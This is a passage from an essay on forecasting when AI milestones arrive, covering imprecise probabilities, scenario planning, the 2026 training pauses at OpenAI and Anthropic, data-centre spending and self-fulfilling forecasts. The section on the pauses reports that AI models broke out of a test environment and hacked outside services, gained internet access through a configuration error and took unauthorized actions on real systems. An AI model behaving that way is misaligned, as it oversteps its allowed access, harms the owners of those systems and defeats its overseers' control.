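The same thing happened to *AI 2027*. Second Thoughts cites an early grading by *AI 2027*'s own team that put the uplift from AI at 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures aren't identical, but moving every date later in response to the first would have made the forecast less accurate by the second.

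A forecaster who thinks unknown factors are more likely to delay a milestone than hasten it may still need to raise her probability of a very early date. Suppose her model assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and gives a median wait of 36 months, a 10% chance that the milestone arrives within 18 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 72. She then assigns a 20% chance that unknown factors halve the wait, a 40% chance that they double it and a 40% chance that they make no difference.

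| | Model alone | With unknown factors |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives within 18 months | 10% | 14% |
| Median wait | 36 months | 42 months |
| Takes more than 72 months | 10% | 24% |

She thinks a doubled wait is twice as likely as a halved one, so her median moves half a year later. But the chance of arrival within 18 months also rises, because halving the wait makes arrival that early five times as likely as in the model. In this example, that chance rises as long as halving is at least about a quarter as likely as doubling.

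Using the outside view alone for the second term doesn't have this effect. In the invented forecast at the start, the median was in the autumn of 2030 and the chance for 2027 was 8%. Suppose we give a 20% weight to the semi-informative priors, which Epoch AI reads as implying a 6% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2100. The median moves to about the end of 2031 and the 90th percentile to after 2100, but the chance for 2027 falls below 7.6%. The forecast moves later and stretches only at its late end. To widen both ends, the second term has to include futures in which AI arrives sooner than the model predicts.

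Forecasters should usually widen the late tail more than the early one. Companies need months to train and test a new system, which limits how much time an unexpected breakthrough can save, but an unexpected obstacle could last for decades.

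## Giving ranges or scenarios instead of one probability

A widened forecast still gives one probability for each date, and the forecaster often has little evidence for the numbers she used to widen it. Some economists and philosophers think people shouldn't give a number they have no basis for. A forecaster who agrees can state a range of probabilities, or describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is.

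### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne producer doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this risk, and he used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to count similar cases. He thought most business decisions involved uncertainty in this sense.

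John Maynard Keynes argued in a 1937 article that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some future outcomes. "We simply do not know," he wrote of matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and how soon a new invention would become obsolete.

A long slowdown in AI seems closer to Keynes's example of a European war, whose probability he thought nobody could calculate, than to Knight's example of bursting champagne bottles, whose rate producers can measure. Forecasters can count past restrictions on technology, but the estimated rate could vary fifteenfold depending on which technologies they compare with AI. If a forecaster says only that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, readers can't see how little evidence supports that number.

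*Radical Uncertainty* (2020), by the economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King, updates the argument. One of their examples is the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan. President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living there, ranging from 40% or lower to 95%. Obama later said that such numbers had disguised the uncertainty instead of providing useful information.

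Kay and King also point out that people often can't list everything that might happen, let alone say how likely each possibility is. In 2015, for example, few forecasters could have given a probability for a worldwide investment boom set off by a chatbot, because the idea wouldn't have occurred to them. Kay and King want decision-makers to work out what is going on, settle on the most convincing account of it, and choose plans that will still work if that account is wrong.

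### Calculating with a range

A forecaster can decline to give a single probability and still reason with numbers. *Imprecise probabilities* (Bradley, 2014) introduces a family of methods that supporters consider more natural than ordinary probability. The forecaster keeps every probability distribution she considers reasonable instead of choosing one. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that any of these distributions assigns to it. In an example from *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), a weather forecaster with limited data puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 50% and 70%.

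The forecaster who gave a milestone a 55% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one might now put the chance of a slowdown anywhere from 10% to 60%. Her probability for the milestone then ranges from 31%, if the chance of a slowdown is 60%, to 51%, if it is 10%. If she is also unsure about the technology and allows ten points either way on the 55% and the 15%, the range widens to between 21% and 61%. Half of that width comes from uncertainty about politics and half from uncertainty about the technology.

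She could instead treat every value from 10% to 60% as equally likely. That would make the chance of a slowdown 35% and the chance of the milestone 41%. Someone who prefers ranges would object that she has no more reason to assume the values are equally likely than to pick any one of them.

Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first implies a probability below a third and the second implies one above a third. A cautious person who gives black a range of probabilities from zero to two thirds could consistently make both choices.

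A range is sometimes enough for a decision. Suppose a minister can spend £10 million on a team of AI inspectors who will save £40 million if the milestone arrives by 2030. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 25%, as it is throughout a range of 31% to 51%. If the team costs £16 million, the chance has to be above 40%, which falls inside the range, so the minister needs a further rule. If she assumes the worst case, 31%, she will refuse, and if she averages the two ends, she will get 41% and narrowly accept.

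### When learning widens the range

One objection to ranges is that new information can make them wider. Suppose a government has secretly decided whether to order a slowdown, and you put the chance that it will at between 10% and 60%. Someone also tosses a fair coin out of your sight. An official who knows both results tells you only whether they "match", meaning heads with a slowdown or tails without one. If s is the chance of a slowdown, then

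P(heads | match) = 0.5s / (0.5s + 0.5(1 − s)) = s.

If the official says they match, your probability for heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 60%. If he says they don't, the range is 40% to 90%. Either answer leaves you less sure about the coin, an effect statisticians call dilation.

It can lead to odd decisions. A bet that pays £12 on heads and loses £10 on tails is worth £1 on average before the official speaks. Someone who judges bets by their worst case will refuse it after either answer, because her worst-case expected loss is £7.80 after one and £1.20 after the other. She might therefore pay to avoid free information, which a forecaster with a single probability would never have reason to do.

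Defenders of ranges reply that the new range is correct, because the coin result now depends on something the bettor knows little about. A forecaster who had put the slowdown at exactly 35% would now give heads a 35% or 65% chance, which would be no better founded than her original guess. The bettor can also avoid the problem by deciding in advance to accept the bet whatever the official says, which is worth £1 on average under every distribution she considers reasonable. A milder case might arise in AI when a laboratory postpones a model without explaining why, since how to interpret the delay depends on whether managers chose to slow down or were disappointed with the model.

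Ordinary evidence usually narrows a range. If k out of n comparable cases led to a slowdown, a method from the statistician Peter Walley puts the chance for the next case between k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2). With no cases, the range is 0 to 100%. With one slowdown in ten cases it is 8% to 25%, and with ten in a hundred it is 10% to 12%. Laplace's rule gives only the midpoint of the range, so it can give the same answer for a little evidence as for a lot. AI forecasters have few comparable cases, so their range will probably stay wide for years.

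### Why ranges are hard to score

The obvious ways to extend a proper scoring rule to ranges don't reward honesty. If Ana receives the Brier score of whichever number in her range turns out best, she should always answer "0 to 100%". If she receives the score of the worst number, she can never lose by replacing her range with one number from inside it. If she receives the average of the scores at the two ends, she can improve it by reporting a narrower range than she believes. That average is (m − o)² + w², where m is the range's midpoint, w is its half-width, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

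Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule whose score is a single number that changes continuously with the forecast can always make the honest range the uniquely best answer. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce must give up either his view that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth or his view that they can be imprecise.

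Singh and colleagues think the difficulty comes from leaving out the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a set of distributions can't tell which report would serve her best, because the answer depends on which distribution she uses. The user can settle this by announcing a method for dealing with the range, such as averaging or assuming the worst, but the forecaster may then have no reason to report the range honestly. If she knows that the user will average 31% and 51%, for example, she loses nothing by reporting 36% to 46%, which has the same average. The user should therefore reveal only the probability of using each method and then pick one at random, so that the forecaster has to report the whole range honestly to do well. This could work between an adviser and a client, but a published AI timeline has thousands of readers who don't share a method.

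### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Large institutions use a simpler system, in which experts say how likely something is and, separately, how good their grounds are for saying so. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads with high confidence, while a forecaster might give a slowdown the same 50% chance with low confidence.

In a 2010 guidance note, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) set out how to match the precision of a finding to the evidence for it. The IPCC rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. It uses its likelihood scale only when it knows enough. If it knows only the direction of a change, it states the direction. With better evidence it can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution.

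An AI forecaster could copy this. She might say only that an AI disaster would make regulation more likely, give a range for the risk of a war over Taiwan, and give a full distribution for the growth of computing power.

Intelligence services in Britain and the United States have similar scales, although the same words stand for different numbers.

| | IPCC | British intelligence | American intelligence |
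|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25–35% | 20–45% |
| Near even | 33–66% | 40–50% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Very or highly likely | 90–100% | 80–90% | 80–95% |

Probability words are also hard to combine. If two independent events are both "likely" on the British scale, the chance that both happen is between 30% and 56%, a range that runs from "unlikely" to "likely".

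Analysts mix up likelihood and confidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) discusses the American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The report included a scale of likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or had weaker grounds for believing it.

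A confidence rating would be more informative if it came with numbers. A forecaster could put the probability of a slowdown at 35% and add that a month of research might move her estimate to anywhere between 20% and 50%.

### Planning with scenarios

Scenario planners usually leave probabilities out. They start from a decision, list the forces that could affect it, and build three or four stories around the ones that are both important and hard to predict. Then they check how each plan would do in each story, and choose signs that would show which story was coming true.

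The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. Before the oil shock of October 1973, Pierre Wack and his colleagues had shown managers a scenario in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. Admirers say this helped Shell react faster than its competitors. But it is one success, and nobody keeps count of the scenarios that companies wrote and never used.

The table shows how scenarios can guide a choice. The scores, out of 100, are invented.

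| Plan | Milestone in 2028 | Milestone in 2035 | Milestone after 2050 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Steady investment in testing | 60 | 75 | 70 | 20 |
| Wait and see | 10 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The last column shows the furthest each plan falls below the best plan in any scenario. Steady investment never falls more than 20 points below, so a planner who wants to avoid serious regret would choose it without estimating how likely the 2028 scenario is.

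Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts as scenarios for planning. Governments could prepare for an early arrival of AGI without first agreeing how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. Some policies are useful whenever AGI comes, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't. Governments should say which timeline a policy depends on.

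They would also tie different policies to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous model poses a risk before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue regardless. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on wages and jobs, although the programmes that provide it take years to build.

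The advice on when to change course is less definite. Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against treating these as trip wires, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without governments doing much in response. Redwood Research found that AI can often complete huge software tasks when the results are easy to check, but people could reasonably disagree about whether this meets the first trigger.

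Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the policies meant to work in every scenario would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years. They also note that fear of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of spending, although money spent on unlikely dangers can't be spent on present ones. Anyone deciding how much to spend therefore has to consider how likely the dangers are.

Scenarios can mislead because a detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding an event to a scenario can never make it more likely.

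### The case for numbers

People who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose the minister chooses steady investment over the emergency programme, and considers the two later scenarios equally likely. If p is the probability of the 2028 scenario, the emergency programme is worth 40 + 40p on average and steady investment is worth 72.5 − 12.5p. Steady investment is the better choice only if p is below about 62%. She may not have thought about that threshold, but she would have to change her plan if she came to believe that p was 80%.

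Keynes accepted something like this when he wrote that people who have to act behave as though they had calculated the odds. The calculation above also supports ranges to some extent, because a minister who believes p is between 10% and 60% will choose the same plan anywhere in that range and doesn't need a more precise estimate.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, discuss the objection that unique events have no probability. Others have replied that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on what you compare it with. Knight's champagne producer counts his bottles together even though no two are identical. So researchers can test whether forecasters can put useful numbers on political events.

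Vague words can also seriously mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in a report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. The report's author had expected readers to take it to mean "not too good".

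Official scales for probability words reduce misreading but don't eliminate it. When David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing numbers next to the words helped. Researchers can score vague forecasts by asking readers what probability they infer from the wording, as in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, but the scores then depend partly on how those readers interpret the words.

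The best evidence on the value of precise probabilities comes from Friedman and colleagues. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments funded by the American government. The forecasts answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers calculated Brier scores before and after rounding each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band. With three equal bands, everything above 67% became 83.3%. They measured the loss from rounding as the percentage increase in a group's average score on a question, so a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 was a loss of 25%.

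| Average loss of accuracy | Seven official American terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Dividing probabilities into three bands, which correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, loses a lot of information. So does using two bands, which correspond to phrases such as "we judge" that imply only that something is probably true. The official seven-term scale loses very little for most people, partly because its bands are narrow near 0 and 100%.

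The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large because their original scores were so good. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25%, the middle of the lower of two bands, raises the penalty to 0.0625, 156 times as much. The median losses were smaller, at 142% for two bands and 1.7% for the official terms. On average, a superforecaster could usefully distinguish about eleven levels of probability.

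The ability to make fine distinctions seems fairly easy to improve. Forecasters who had an hour of training or worked in teams did this better, while education and scores on a mathematics test made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. But rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities, those below 14% or above 86%, slightly improved the median score, probably because many of these forecasters were overconfident.

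This doesn't show that AI timeline forecasters can be equally precise. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that we can't use the data to judge forecasts several years ahead. The researchers also rounded the forecasts after people had made them, so the study didn't test ranges from forecasters who believed they had no single number to give.

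Some evidence suggests that asking for numbers changes how people think. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But professionals who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially the less accurate ones.

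An AI forecaster can give a number without pretending to be very precise. A commenter on the forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* noted that forecasts of 39.845% and 40% get almost the same score, so rounding to the nearest five points makes little difference, except near 0 and 100%. The forecaster could publish 40% for the milestone and add that it would be about 30% at one end of her range for a slowdown and 50% at the other. Someone can then score the 40%, and a minister can check whether his plan would change anywhere between 30% and 50%.

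## How much policy and investment have moved the pace of AI

The factors a forecasting model leaves out matter little if they move its forecast date by only a few weeks. The events of 2026 give some idea of how large their effects are. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, the American government declined to slow AI down, and the four biggest spenders on AI data centres planned to spend about 75% more on buildings and equipment than in 2025.

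### Stopping for a while and growing more slowly

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and each doubling takes four months, so it arrives in 40 months. If all work stops for two weeks and then resumes at the old pace, the milestone arrives two weeks late. If a new rule instead stretches every doubling to six months, the milestone arrives in 60 months, 20 months late. Unlike the delay from the stop, the delay from the slower pace depends on how far away the milestone is, because it grows by two months for every doubling that remains.

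A slower pace that lasts only for a time falls in between. If the doubling time rises from d to d′ for a period L, the delay is

L × (1 − d/d′).

A year at six months per doubling instead of four therefore costs 12 × (1 − 4/6) = 4 months.

A pause at one company may delay overall AI progress less than it delays that company. If the leading company stops for six weeks and its closest rival is two weeks behind, the rival takes the lead and the best available AI arrives only two weeks later than it would have.

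### What the laboratories stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after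 20 July. The delay was shorter if OpenAI had planned to start the run after 20 July.

A second stop followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI spotted the problem on 20 September. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

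OpenAI also withheld a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new flagship, depending on the October date OpenAI had intended for GPT-6.1. They also got a later version, which may have made up for some of the wait.

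Anthropic's pauses in training are harder to date. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and a British government test in which another Claude model took unauthorized actions. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company paused some training of unreleased models for "several weeks". OODA Loop adds that the pause covered the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, and that most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

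| Company | What it stopped or withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August, at most 39 days after the shutdown of 20 July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
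| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No end date given by 31 August |

Even if OpenAI's large run lost the full 39 days and the September pause added another 11, the total delay would be 50 days, which is small compared with forecast ranges of several years.

### What changed after the pauses

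The companies' new precautions could affect the pace of AI more than the pauses, because the precautions continue after training resumes. OpenAI now monitors what its models do during training and estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If total computing power is fixed, that would leave about a sixth less for the activity itself.

This works more like a one-off delay than a permanently slower pace. If OpenAI's computing power doubles every year, the company makes up the lost sixth in log₂(1.2) years, or a little over three months, and stays about that far behind where it would have been. The delay would grow only if monitoring took an increasing share of computing power, or if having less computing power also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

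Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI has also decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has better safeguards. The models train on stored copies of web pages instead. If they learn nearly as much this way, the decision will have little effect on progress, but if they don't, every later model could improve more slowly. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison.

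Anthropic's largest loss may have been people's time. Gizmodo reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in early April, and that this work took priority over research where necessary. Researchers in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, also took on security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its normal work.

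### Whether the results show it

No published measure of capability clearly shows any of these pauses. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If a pause had taken three full weeks out of that year, the estimate without it would have been about 2.0. METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to detect that difference.

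OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Both pauses fell between those months, but two figures seven months apart can't show whether the rate would have reached 46% a few weeks earlier without the pauses.

The September pause may also be visible in another of the report's figures. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. If a researcher used no agents for 11 of September's 30 days and otherwise used them at the same rate in both months, her daily average would have been 58% higher in October. Some researchers probably switched to older models during the pause, so its true effect on the average was likely smaller. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it averaged the days. The figure measures only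 how much researchers used AI, and their models could have kept improving during the pause.

A third measure, log-perplexity, can't show how much OpenAI's announced pauses slowed progress. It is a model's average error when predicting the next piece of a text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8, with "a steep acceleration in 2026". But the measure covers pretraining, and the pauses were mostly of reinforcement learning, so the curve could have looked much the same even if they had lasted for months. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

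Release dates don't suggest a slowdown. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two models were released eleven weeks apart. But companies choose when to release their models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much progress it had expected to make in that time.

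### What the government did

No government ordered any of these stops. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official said in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February.

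Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, he and six of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that he also promised never to "stifle" AI. Zvi wrote that the stock market fell so far in late November that Trump intervened to have Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. So forecasters who add government action to their models shouldn't assume that it always slows AI down.

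The accord could still lead to something stronger. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as a way to further the accord's goals. Such a limit would not slow a company until the company reached it. Progress beyond it would then stop until safety research caught up, which could take weeks or years. Forecasters would have to predict progress in safety research as well as in capabilities to estimate the limit's effect.

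### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four biggest spenders on AI data centres, spent $410 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). By the end of April, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, as Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported. They had spent $496.7 billion by the end of September, and in early November Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, put the likely total for the year at up to $740 billion.

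This doesn't mean AI progress sped up by 77%. Some of the money paid for higher prices, especially for memory chips. New data centres also take time to build, and companies need their chips for other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, while training a model with a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4 would have needed 800,000 running for months. A company would need ten times as much capacity each year to make a leap of that size every two years.

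Spending has to rise quickly just to keep computing power growing at its past rate. Forecasters who extend that trend have already assumed that investors will keep paying for it, so their forecasts fail to account for investment only when spending rises faster or slower than the trend requires.

A simple calculation shows what a departure could do. The four companies will have spent about $1,150 billion over 2025 and 2026. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The table treats computing power as proportional to total spending since the start of 2025, ignoring older equipment, price changes and differences between the groups of companies.

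| Spending in 2027 | Growth in computing power that year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,163 billion, the high estimate | 101% | 12 months |
| $740 billion, the same as in 2026 | 64% | 17 months |
| $370 billion, half as much | 32% | 30 months |

If investors panicked and spending fell by half, the companies would still have more computing power at the end of 2027 than at the start. But their computing power would take two and a half times as long to double as under the high estimate, and the doubling time would lengthen each year that spending stayed low. A collapse in investment could therefore delay a distant milestone by far more than the pauses of 2026.

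The risk of such a fall has grown because the companies have almost run out of spare income. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion, barely more than they invested, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, the surplus had been $144 billion. The companies will have to fund much of any further growth in investment from loans, shareholders or savings. Investors were already nervous in the autumn, when the four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. The companies still planned to spend another $232 billion before the end of the year.

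AI research has lost funding before. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that AI had not achieved what its researchers had promised, and that methods that worked on small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain then stopped funding most university AI research, and large-scale public funding returned only with the Alvey programme in 1983. The American military also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s.

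A decade with little money slows research, so this "AI winter" is a better warning for long forecasts than any pause in 2026. But the cuts followed disappointing results, and some of the slowdown would have happened anyway. Governments also paid for most AI research at the time, while today's companies have large revenues of their own. One critical report is therefore less of a threat to their funding, though they are more exposed to the bond market.

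### Why it is hard to attribute a delay

Measuring how much a pause slowed AI progress would require comparing it with a world in which the pause never happened. The closest substitute is a rival that kept going. Anthropic seemed to be one in mid-August, when it insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI announcing its pause days later. Two weeks after that, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, so it could no longer serve as the comparison.

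Meta was the next candidate for comparison, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with OpenAI that same month. But Meta had different models and was further behind. A rival may also speed up because the leader has paused, and the difference between them would then overstate how much the pause slowed the leader.

The laboratories know the most about how much progress they gave up, but they don't publish it. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of its report. The company said that explaining what was speeding it up would help others go faster. A laboratory could reveal much less and still be useful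 if, after each pause, it published the planned and actual finish dates of the runs it stopped.

Statistics from many pauses could mislead too, because companies and governments react to capability. Suppose a laboratory usually improves by 10 points a quarter on some test, but by 20 in a quarter with a breakthrough. Breakthroughs alarm its managers, so they pause in those quarters, which reduces the gain by 3 points. The laboratory then gains 17 points in quarters with a pause and 10 in the others. Someone who compared them would conclude that pausing adds 7 points. The same problem arises with 2026, which had both the best-known pauses and unusually fast progress.

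### Which slowdowns a forecast can ignore

Suppose governments agreed after one year to a binding limit that stretched every later doubling to 12 months. For the milestone that is 40 months away, three doublings would be complete by then and seven would remain, so it would arrive after 12 + 84 = 96 months, or 56 months late. A 1% chance of such an agreement delays the average date by 0.56 months, about as much as a 17-day pause that is certain to happen.

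Forecasters can therefore ignore short pauses, but they can't ignore a binding agreement, even an unlikely one. Someone who makes her forecast conditional on no slowdown could define a slowdown as anything that sets the leading company back by at least three months, which is longer than all of OpenAI's known pauses in 2026 combined. If she instead adjusts a model by judgement, adding weeks for such pauses would count them twice, because a trend measured through the autumn of 2026 already includes their effect.

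A simulation needs separate rates for short pauses and lasting limits. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed three training pauses in under two months, but a company can decide to pause by itself within days, so these pauses are very weak evidence of how often rival governments will agree to a limit and enforce it. A lasting limit or a funding collapse would delay AI progress by years, which is another reason to widen the late end of a forecast more than the early end.

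It is more honest to give the chance of a binding agreement as a range than as a single figure. After one year without such an agreement, Walley's method puts the chance of an agreement in the next year between 0 and 67%. Planners who use scenarios can leave out short pauses, but they should include one scenario with a binding limit and another in which funding runs out.

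## How public forecasts and narratives change what they predict

A forecast can help cause events a model leaves out. Governments might agree to a binding limit because forecasters had convinced them that superhuman AI was close, and investors might keep paying for data centres for the same reason. How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to forecasts, which nobody has measured for AI.

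### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that was sound until a rumour spread in 1932 that it couldn't pay its depositors. So many of them believed the rumour and tried to withdraw their money that the bank failed. A prediction that a bank will fail can therefore cause the failure, unlike a prediction of when Halley's comet will return, which has no effect on the comet's orbit.

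The sociologist Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right from the beginning. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal" or self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

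Either kind is hard to tell from an ordinary prediction. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the expectation may have helped, or the teacher may have recognized talent. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, says the test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Researchers can run this test in a school by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential, but they can't run it on the AI industry because there is only one, which leaves no comparison group.

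### A correct forecast that people react to

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Economists had worried that this was impossible, because people would react to the forecast, the forecaster would correct it for their reaction, they would react to the correction, and so on forever.

Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody is alarmed, and every ten points on the published forecast alarm governments enough to lower that chance by four points. If p is the published probability, the true chance is

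R(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p.

Announcing 60% makes the true chance 36%. Announcing 36% instead makes it about 46%, so that forecast is wrong too. An announced probability p is correct only if p = 0.6 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%.

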